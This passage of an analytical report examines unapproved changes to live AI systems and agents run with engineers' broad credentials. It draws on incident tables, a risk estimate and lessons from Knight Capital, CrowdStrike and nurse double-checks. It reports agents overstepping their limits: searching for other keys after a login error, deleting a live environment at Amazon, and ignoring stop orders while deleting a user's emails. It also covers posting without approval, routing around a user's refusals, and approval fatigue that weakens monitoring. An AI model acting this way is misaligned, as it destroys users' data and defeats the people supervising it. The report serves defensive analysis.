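| Unclear | Grok posts antisemitic replies, July 2025 | xAI's published prompt history lacked a relevant line |
| Unclear (three cases) | Coding agents damage or disrupt live systems at Amazon Web Services, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, 2025–26 | Whether anyone broke a rule by giving the agents access is disputed or unknown |
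| Unclear | A Meta employee follows an agent's bad advice, March 2026 | It is unclear whether the change needed approval |
| Unclear | Engineers at COEMPT, an Indian company, allegedly put students' data into Gemini, May 2026 | It is unclear whether managers had agreed |
| Unclear | A Meta model gets online and hacks another firm, disclosed August 2026 | It is unclear whether a person or a faulty set-up let it online |
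| Unclear | Radiology research at Weill Cornell Medicine uses patient data in AI tools, discovered September 2026 | The use was unauthorised, but it is unclear how many people took part |
| Unclear | Trajectory Labs' test agents try to exploit Epoch AI's website, October 2026 | Epoch had not approved the first of three events, but Trajectory was running the tests |

Of the 20 cases, one is a lone bypass, six are authorised decisions, three are misconfigurations and ten are unclear. If all the unclear cases were lone bypasses, the share of lone bypasses would rise from 5 per cent to 55 per cent. The true share is probably much closer to 5 per cent, because several of the unclear cases look more like faulty test set-ups or poorly supervised agents. Still, the table doesn't show whether most unsafe deployments are authorised.

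### Why the record is skewed

Companies differ greatly in how much they disclose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the testing organisation METR, used an AI agent to search public documents for incidents involving other agents. It found 24 that were described in enough detail to use, 21 from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. It is very unlikely that Anthropic had seven times as many incidents as OpenAI and that other developers had none. Companies anonymously shared two further incidents with METR, so at least some companies have incidents they will describe only anonymously.

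Unapproved changes are probably even harder to find than agent failures. If a change does no harm, nobody has an incident to report. Outsiders noticed the Grok edits, but an edit to an AI tool that only a company's accountants use could cause serious errors without any outsider noticing.

The opposite bias arises because blaming "one employee" is convenient for companies and gives journalists a simple story. Gizmodo noted in *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* that xAI strongly suggested in May 2025 that an insider was responsible, but avoided the language one would expect if it meant an employee. The AI Incident Database lists less careful headlines, including one from CNN about a "rogue employee" and another from the New York Times about an employee's change. The table's only case of one person bypassing approval therefore depends on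 an inference that one person acted, which is plausible for an edit made at 3:15 in the morning but not established.

### An illustrative estimate

Without a reliable count, the best alternative is to break the risk into parts and see which matter. The expected number of harmful changes per year is the number of people with access, multiplied by the average number of unapproved changes each attempts per year, the share of attempts that get past the company's controls, and the share of those changes that do harm.

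Suppose that 1,000 people can change a company's live AI systems, and that each tries to do so without approval once every 50 years on average. The company should then expect 20 attempts a year. If 10 per cent get past its controls, it should expect two unapproved changes to reach production each year. If 5 per cent of those do harm, it should expect about one harmful change every ten years.

The expected number of harmful changes over five years is 0.5. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. Controls that let through only 1 per cent of attempts would reduce this chance to about 5 per cent.

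These figures are illustrative. The next table shows how much the result changes with other assumptions, keeping the number of people at 1,000.

| Assumptions | Attempts per person per year | Share past controls | Share harmful | Harmful changes per year | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.02 | 10% | 5% | 0.1 | 39% |
| Better controls | 0.02 | 1% | 5% | 0.01 | 5% |
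| Fewer attempts | 0.002 | 10% | 5% | 0.01 | 5% |
| Everything low | 0.002 | 1% | 1% | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| Everything high | 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 20 | nearly 100% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 100,000. The highest seems unlikely, since a company would have trouble hiding 20 harmful changes a year, but the range is hard to narrow much further.

The number of people with access is the only input to this estimate that a company can look up. Its access records should show who can edit a prompt, change a feature flag or replace a model, although they may be out of date. Outsiders have to guess the number. Reducing the number of people with access from 1,000 to 100 would lower the estimate as much as making the controls ten times as effective.

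The starting value of 0.02 is a guess, because there is only indirect evidence about attempts. The surveys of shadow AI, which might suggest that rule-breaking is common, measure a much easier and less serious act. Verizon reports that, across almost 270,000 work computers monitored by one of its contributors, about 1 in 500 employees had accessed extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. That is 0.002 per person, a tenth of the starting value, but Verizon does not give a period for it, and viewing such material has little in common with editing a prompt. The surveys and Verizon's figure suggest that measured rates of serious misconduct can be far below the rates of everyday rule-breaking that people admit to.

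Public cases are almost no help in estimating the share of attempts that get past controls, because blocked attempts rarely make the news. Companies' confidence in their controls isn't a safe guide either. Harness' *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026), a survey by a vendor of software-delivery tools, found that companies deploying AI agents reported confidence of about 75 per cent in areas such as testing, security and reversing bad changes, but in most of those areas they lacked the controls that would have justified it. A company could get a better estimate by asking a few trusted engineers to attempt harmless unapproved changes and recording how many succeed. If 3 out of 30 changes got through, that would give some support to an estimate of 10 per cent, though a sample that small would leave a wide margin of error.

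The share of unapproved changes that do harm is also a guess. To measure it, a company would need a list of all its unapproved changes, including the harmless ones that nobody noticed. The share probably depends on the controls. Automated tests that block obviously dangerous edits would make the changes that get through safer on average, while controls that only honest people obey would make them more dangerous. Multiplying the four numbers is reasonable only if each share is a share of what the previous step let through.

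Even a well-measured average would be a poor guide to the worst case because, like DORA's failure rate, it ignores how much harm each change does. Suppose that 99 in 100 harmful changes cost a company $100,000 and the other one costs $1 billion. The average cost is about $10.1 million. At 0.1 harmful changes a year, the company should expect a billion-dollar one only once in 1,000 years. Twenty similar companies would have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one in a decade. Most likely, then, they would see only $100,000 incidents in those ten years, and the industry would put the average cost of a harmful change at $100,000, about a hundredth of the true figure.

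## Engineers who give AI agents too much access

A company's list of people who can change its live systems leaves out the AI agents that work under those people's accounts. When an engineer gives an agent her credentials, no launch review takes place because the company isn't releasing anything, and she may not think of it as a change to a live system.

### How an agent gets its power

A coding agent on an engineer's laptop runs with her account's credentials. The company's servers check what the account is allowed to do, but not whether a person or a model entered the command.

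Most accounts have far more permissions than their owners need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts and other identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions. The extra permissions persist because people hardly ever use them, so they rarely cause trouble. An agent is more likely to use them, because it may try one approach after another until something works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking for help, searched configuration files for other keys. An engineer who runs an agent on her machine therefore gives it access to every key it can find there, including those she has forgotten.

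To use the keys, the agent also needs tools, such as one that queries a database or sends email. An engineer could connect only the tools a task requires, but she often doesn't know in advance which ones it will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials from the start.

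Models don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also cites tests on 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases. At Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control. And if an agent can use the command line, restricting its other tools hardly matters, because it can do almost anything the account allows.

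Confirmation prompts are meant to keep the engineer in charge. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for the user's approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Many users soon write allow-rules, which approve a whole class of commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

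Some of these rules allowed any command. Many more allowed anything that ran through Python or another programming language, which is nearly as broad, since a short Python script can delete a folder or shut down a server. Depending on how one reads Anthropic's percentages, between a quarter and a half of active command-line users had in effect approved everything in advance. Research cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also shows that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. For example, a rule that made sense for a test database still applies when the engineer connects to the real one.

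Finally, she can turn the prompts off. Claude Code's option for this has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. Even so, 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Unless her employer has locked the setting, she doesn't need anyone's approval, and nobody else is told.

An agent that runs without approval prompts can act before a colleague has time to object. In code review, a change waits for colleagues to check it, but a command that an agent runs directly on a live system takes effect without that wait. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when he realised it had begun destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish what was real from what it could safely delete. He recovered the data with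 help from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) quotes Grigorev's admission that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish.

The same thing could happen at an AI company on a much larger scale. During a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand running units of software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check stopped the agent.

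Colleagues may have little record of what an agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that only 20 per cent logged or audited their agents' actions. The study recommends that teams review an agent's actions separately from the code it writes.

### Why near-automatic approval protects so little

Anthropic at first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. Users evidently do read some requests, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

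To test how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but 110 of the 1,053 commands would have got past both the tester and the checker.

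Anthropic was promoting the checker, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers also had nothing to lose if a practice database disappeared, and an engineer protecting her own company's data might be more careful. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, and the command was supposed to be obvious. Even if real engineers caught it three times as often, they would still miss it more than half the time.

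Engineers may stop checking an agent's approval requests carefully because so few are dangerous. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. The engineer would see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days and would have to notice it while thinking about something else. Security researchers call this loss of attention approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability. It also mentions that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attackers causing it deliberately, by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

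Many developers don't always check AI-generated code, even though they distrust it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. The survey found that 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it.

Users who read approval prompts can also approve harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information. For instance, a request to run a script named "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script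 contains. Because the paper studied only reports of damage, it can't show how often approval prevents it.

Refusing permission does not always stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when a user refuses. If an engineer rejects a command because she dislikes its purpose, the agent may pursue the same purpose with a different command.

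The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting an agent instead of approving each action may be a sensible way to supervise an hour of code editing, most of which the engineer can undo, but it is little use against a single command that deletes a database in a second.

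Approval prompts have a more basic limit, which is that the engineer who answers them also set the task and wants it finished. Her approval shows, at best, that the agent is doing what she wants, so it can't replace a second person's approval at a company that requires one.

Anthropic made its automated checker the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. Among real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the checker. But people probably choose a mode to suit the task, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the checker missed 17 per cent, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.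 *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of research systems and commercial agents, describes a choice between burdening users heavily with requests and relying on automated judgement that offers little transparency. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. In mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them, with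 the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and calling the disruption "an extremely limited event". Amazon said the disruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless users configure it differently. Amazon also argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

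The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. TechTarget noted that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. In both accounts, the agent or the engineer running it had too much access. A 13-hour outage can also be limited in scope, although Amazon's description of it as "brief" would be hard to defend.

The newspaper had also reported a second outage, involving another of Amazon's AI tools, and quoted a senior AWS employee who called both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon responded that it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. This denial covered only AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Too little information is public to judge what the tool did.

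Amazon is right that any tool with these permissions could have deleted the environment, and so could a person with the same role. But its argument leaves out the choice to delete it, and few engineers would try to fix a live system by deleting it first. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of defending its AI's reputation more energetically than its engineers'. Quinn makes a living partly by criticising AWS, but Amazon sells Kiro and so had a commercial reason to blame the person. The newspaper's anonymous sources may have had their own motives.

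After the outage, Amazon introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company hadn't said who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access for an agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

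### Bad advice at Meta

An agent with hardly any access can still do harm if a person with more access follows its advice. In the March 2026 incident at Meta, a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, revealed that the agent then posted its answer without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the agent's bad advice and exposed company and user data for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

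Meta put most of the responsibility on the employee who followed the advice. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the company said the employee knew from a disclaimer in the reply's footer that it came from a bot. It also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that nobody had mishandled user data. Meta is right that the agent didn't change any settings itself, but posting the reply was also an action, and The Information reported that the agent's user had not approved it.

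In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said the agent hadn't needed privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output". The employee held the dangerous permission and could apparently expose the data by following a single piece of advice. Few companies would think to restrict an agent's ability to post on a forum, because it looks harmless.

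Amazon had a similar failure that month. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on the company's retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company insisted that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, but conceded that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

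According to Roytburg, an early version of an internal Amazon document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. A senior vice-president also wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

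### An expert's inbox

Summer Yue directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and connects to services such as email and calendars. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, which helps explain why people give it so much access.

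For weeks Yue had run the agent on a small test inbox without trouble. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue sent messages from her phone ordering it to stop, but it continued. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote.

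Yue thought her inbox was so large that the software had compressed the session and lost her instruction to wait. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compresses earlier material when a long session fills that space. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that compression can lose an instruction given in the chat, while one saved in the agent's memory file survives. Yue said she had made a "rookie mistake" and that her success with the test inbox had made her overconfident.

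She had relied on a one-sentence instruction to limit an agent whose credentials allowed it to delete everything. If she had let it read her mail but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done no harm. The weeks of testing had shown only that the agent obeyed the instruction while it still had it. An engineer who tests an agent on a small copy of a database before connecting it to the real one could make the same mistake with other people's data.

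### Bypass, permitted act or gap in the rules

An engineer in such a case could bypass approval when she gives the agent her access or when the agent then makes a change. Company rules may require someone else's approval for either step, both or neither. Yue was risking her personal email, so no employer's rule seems to have applied, but the employees at Amazon and Meta were working on their employers' systems.

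On a strict reading, a change counts as the engineer's own no matter who or what typed the command. If she needs a colleague's approval to alter a live system, she still needs it when an agent makes the change. The report that Amazon would normally require a second approval supports applying this reading to the Kiro case. People who accept this reading will conclude that the rule was sound and that Amazon should have enforced it.

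A defender of the engineer would reply that she did nothing forbidden, because her employer gave her the role, supplied the agent and let her choose its settings. Amazon also wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. If this defence is right, the outage was an authorised failure, and whoever decided how much access the role should have is responsible. "User error" would then be an odd description, unless the engineer had configured the role herself.

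There may also have been no written rule for the situation. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in US government policy. Most official definitions of insider risk refer to a person or to personnel, so they may not cover an AI model with the same access. The memo is about classified and other high-stakes government work, but a company whose rules tell "engineers" to get approval could have the same problem. In that case, punishing the engineer would be unfair, and stricter enforcement would achieve nothing until the company decided which of an agent's actions need approval, and from whom.

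The public evidence on Kiro best fits a gap in Amazon's approval rules. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which it would hardly have needed to do if an enforced rule had already covered the engineer's role. Amazon may well have had a rule for changes people made by hand that didn't cover work done through Kiro.

Meta's case is different because the engineer who ran the agent didn't approve the post, and so is unlikely to have used it to evade anyone. Only the employee who acted on the post's advice could have bypassed approval, if that change needed approval.

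Even a company's own investigators may struggle to classify such cases. When an agent uses an engineer's account, the log can show her name beside every command, whether she typed it, approved it without reading it, or was away from her computer when it ran.

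## Which technical controls stop a lone change

A log like that helps an investigator only after a change has been made. Other controls automatically block a change until certain conditions are met.

A rule that every prompt edit needs a colleague's approval is enforced only when the software that publishes prompts blocks unapproved edits. A written rule alone won't stop an engineer who hasn't read it or is in a hurry. A company can check whether its rule is enforced by asking what happens when an engineer submits a change without approval. If the change goes live, the rule isn't enforced, even if somebody complains the next day. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025 and somebody still got past it, so at least part of that process probably relied on people choosing to follow it.

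### What the machine refuses to do

Under enforced code review, a company's repository, the shared store for its code, accepts a change only after someone other than its author approves it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the company does this. Google keeps most of its code in a single repository, so it can apply the rule in one place, and the owners of a system must approve any change to it. Google says it often lacks the same review for changes that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses.

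The programs running on Google's servers might not match the code that somebody reviewed, so Google makes another check whenever anyone starts a program on Borg, the system that runs its software across its data centres.

A build system isolated from the engineers who use it turns source code into a program and attaches a signed certificate. The certificate lists the code that went in and includes a cryptographic hash of the program, a fingerprint that stops matching if anyone alters the program afterwards. When an engineer asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks it against a policy for that service. By default, the policy requires code from the repository, which has generally been reviewed, and requires the same review for any settings supplied at launch. If the program doesn't meet the policy, Borg won't start it or issue the credentials it would need to reach other services, even if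 the engineer has the authority to run that service. The engineer can't relax the policy alone either, because changing it also requires review.

Google Cloud's product announcement *Deploy only what you trust* explains why a company should check the program as well as the person deploying it. If the company checks only the person, a trusted developer can still put a test version into production by accident, or skip the tests because she is in a hurry. Checking the program prevents both, and nobody has to judge the developer's motives.

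Google allows looser policies, or none, for services without access to sensitive data, and in rare cases it lets a service opt out of the refusal if the owners justify it. A separate process checks at least once a day for running programs that break their policy and notifies the owners, which reveals a bad change without preventing it. Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", and that it uses other controls for that work. At an AI company, that exception could cover a large share of the most important changes.

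The system exists mainly to protect user data, but a badly worded prompt can do harm without accessing that data. To protect its chatbot's prompt in the same way, a company would have to store the prompt as configuration and send every edit through the same check.

Code review does not stop someone from directly running a risky command, such as one that deletes a live database. The system can hold such a command until a second authorised person confirms it from a separate account. It must reject confirmation from the requester and from any agent working under the requester's login.

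A company can also give its engineers only temporary access to live systems. An engineer with a task to do requests access and receives a credential that expires after about an hour. If 100 engineers each need one hour of access in a 160-hour working month, on average fewer than one of them has it at any moment. This protects well against accidents, and against agents that find an old key, which will have expired. It protects less against an engineer who has decided to make a particular change, since she can request access like anyone else. Unless another person has to grant the request, temporary access only delays her and leaves a record.

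Engineers sometimes need to run unreviewed code during an outage, so Google also provides emergency access. An engineer can override Borg's refusal by writing a justification. The system then logs the details, including a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. This route deliberately lets one person act alone, so the protection depends on how soon somebody reads the notification. If an engineer used such a route to deploy a bad prompt at 3:15 a.m. and nobody looked until 9 a.m., the prompt would stay live for nearly six hours. A company could shorten that by making emergency changes expire after an hour unless a second person confirms them.

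Software can also enforce a staged rollout by blocking a wider release until the first group has used the change for a set time without trouble. It can automatically withdraw the change if a measurement such as the crash rate passes a limit. Staging can catch mistakes that every reviewer missed, but somebody has to choose the right measurement beforehand. A crash counter would not have detected Grok's remarks about South Africa.

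Two failures from outside the AI companies show what can happen when one of these checks is missing. Neither was a deliberate bypass.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it was updating the software that sent buy and sell orders to stock exchanges, which ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of them and missed the eighth. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), no second technician reviewed the work. Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review, although other groups at the company had written procedures for deploying code. Knight accepted the commission's order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

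The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting arrived on the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg was designed to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and hadn't retested Power Peg, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

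The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted this. That seems right, because a second technician would only have had to check whether the eight servers matched. An automated check could have done this more reliably by blocking the new orders until every server reported the same version.

Other safeguards were missing too. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading and relied instead on people watching a screen.

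Knight released the new code in stages, on a few servers at a time, from 27 July. This didn't reveal the fault, because the orders that triggered it came only on 1 August, when the New York Stock Exchange started the programme they belonged to. A staged rollout can reveal a fault only if people use the new feature during the early stages.

Reversing the change made things worse. While the losses mounted, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg as well. An automatic reversal to the previous version would have done the same. Before a company relies on reversal, it needs to test that the old version still works with everything else that has changed since.

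The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the regulator's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. It also faulted Knight for responding too narrowly to an error in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

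### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways it updated the software. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, small data files that tell the program what to look for, had no such stages. CrowdStrike wanted to send them out quickly as new threats appeared, so it relied on an automated validator to check each one before release.

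At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a content update that crashed the computers loading it. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024), and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the failure to a mismatch between the new file, which required the program to read 21 inputs, and the program, which supplied only 20. The validator was also built to expect 21, so it passed the file. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because their files accepted anything in the twenty-first position, so the program never had to look there. The first content updates of this type, released in March and April, also accepted anything there and caused no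 trouble. CrowdStrike listed their success as one reason it trusted the July update.

An automated check that relies on the same mistaken assumption as the update it checks will always approve the mistake. Releasing an update in stages is less dependent on assumptions because it shows what the update does to real machines. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of those 8.5 million devices first and watched for crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of all of them. CrowdStrike now tests each update on a small group first, then releases it to successively larger groups. It waits and collects data at each step, and reverses the update if it finds a problem. Customers can also decide when and where to install content updates.

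Fast reversal was not enough by itself, because withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet loaded it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows installations online was about 99 per cent of what it had been the week before the update.

CrowdStrike stressed that the content that crashed the computers was "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". An AI company that applies its strictest checks only to code could make the same mistake with its system prompt.

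### Whether a second person notices

Technical controls can ensure that a second person approves a change, but not that she reads or understands it. Experiments on code review suggest that reviewers miss many problems, especially when nobody has told them what to look for.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of whom worked in software, to review a change of roughly 140 lines that contained a security flaw. The researchers did not mention security at first, and only 66 participants found the flaw. After the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, 20 more found it and the other 60 still did not.

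Whether participants found the flaw depended heavily on its type. Some reviewed code with a well-known weakness that lets an outsider run commands on a database, and 52 of those 80 found it on the first review. The other 66 reviewed code that failed to reject negative numbers, and only 14 noticed. People who frequently reviewed code did better.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with 150 participants, in which the researchers planted two flaws in the same change. One exposed sensitive information in an error message, and the other protected passwords with an outdated method. Of the 33 reviewers given no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. One reviewer in this group assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Of the 41 asked to focus on security, 19 found the first flaw and 25 found the second.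 Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in that code.

These reviewers were volunteers looking at unfamiliar code, and nothing bad would happen if they missed something. The flaws were also harder to see than a line of plain English telling Grok to ignore Musk's critics. But the instructions given to the reviewers had a large effect, which fits what happened at Google, where an engineer checked the Street View code line by line for bugs and did not notice what it collected. Reviewers would probably catch more if a company asked them a specific question, such as whether an edit changes what the chatbot will say about a named person, than if it only asked them to approve the edit.

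Hospitals have used second checks for decades, and many require two nurses to verify a medicine before one of them gives it, particularly if the drug is dangerous. In an independent check, each nurse works out the answer separately. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what dose she expects, or something else that could influence the other nurse's answer.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks led to fewer errors than single checks. It rated only three of the studies as good. One linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that high-quality studies were lacking, but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double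 Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using the checks judiciously.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban et al., 2021) is the most informative study for a company considering mandatory approval. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these. The nurses nearly always did one, but it was independent in only 36 cases, or 1 per cent, and primed in 92.5 per cent. The required checks had no significant association with fewer errors. Double-checking was optional for the remaining doses, and nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for the doses they chose to double-check.

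Optional checks may have seemed to work better because nurses chose to check when they were unsure and therefore paid more attention. Nurses may also have chosen to check in calmer conditions, when errors were less likely anyway. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody assigned the checks at random. It does show that people can follow a rule almost perfectly without exercising the independent judgement it was meant to secure. Each check took 6.4 minutes, which adds up to about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

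*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the required double check "performative at best". One nurse said she didn't repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An engineer who approves a colleague's tenth small prompt edit of the week could easily think the same.

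Results from simulated emergencies are more favourable. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* summarises a 2018 trial in which emergency and critical care nurses treated a simulated patient with sepsis. Nurses working alone detected a dosing error 9 per cent of the time, and pairs detected it 33 per cent of the time. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54 and 100 per cent. Noticing a wrong vial may be largely a matter of comparing a label with an order, much like comparing Knight's eight servers, while noticing a wrong dose can require redoing a calculation. Two-thirds of the pairs still missed the dosing error, and approving a new prompt is probably closer to that problem, since the reviewer has to imagine how a model will respond.

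In a 2010 simulation that ECRI also cites, second nurses caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 per cent with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. That prompt may have worked where the code review checklists failed because looking at a wristband is easier than recognising a weak password method. Several programmers in the 2022 experiment said they lacked the knowledge to recognise one.

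Nurses skip or rush double checks for reasons that would be familiar in a software team. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of an available second nurse and the belief that a task carried little risk all played a part. They note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, and that each person may take less care because the other is also responsible. They recommend requiring independent checks mainly for higher-risk situations and giving staff enough time to do them.

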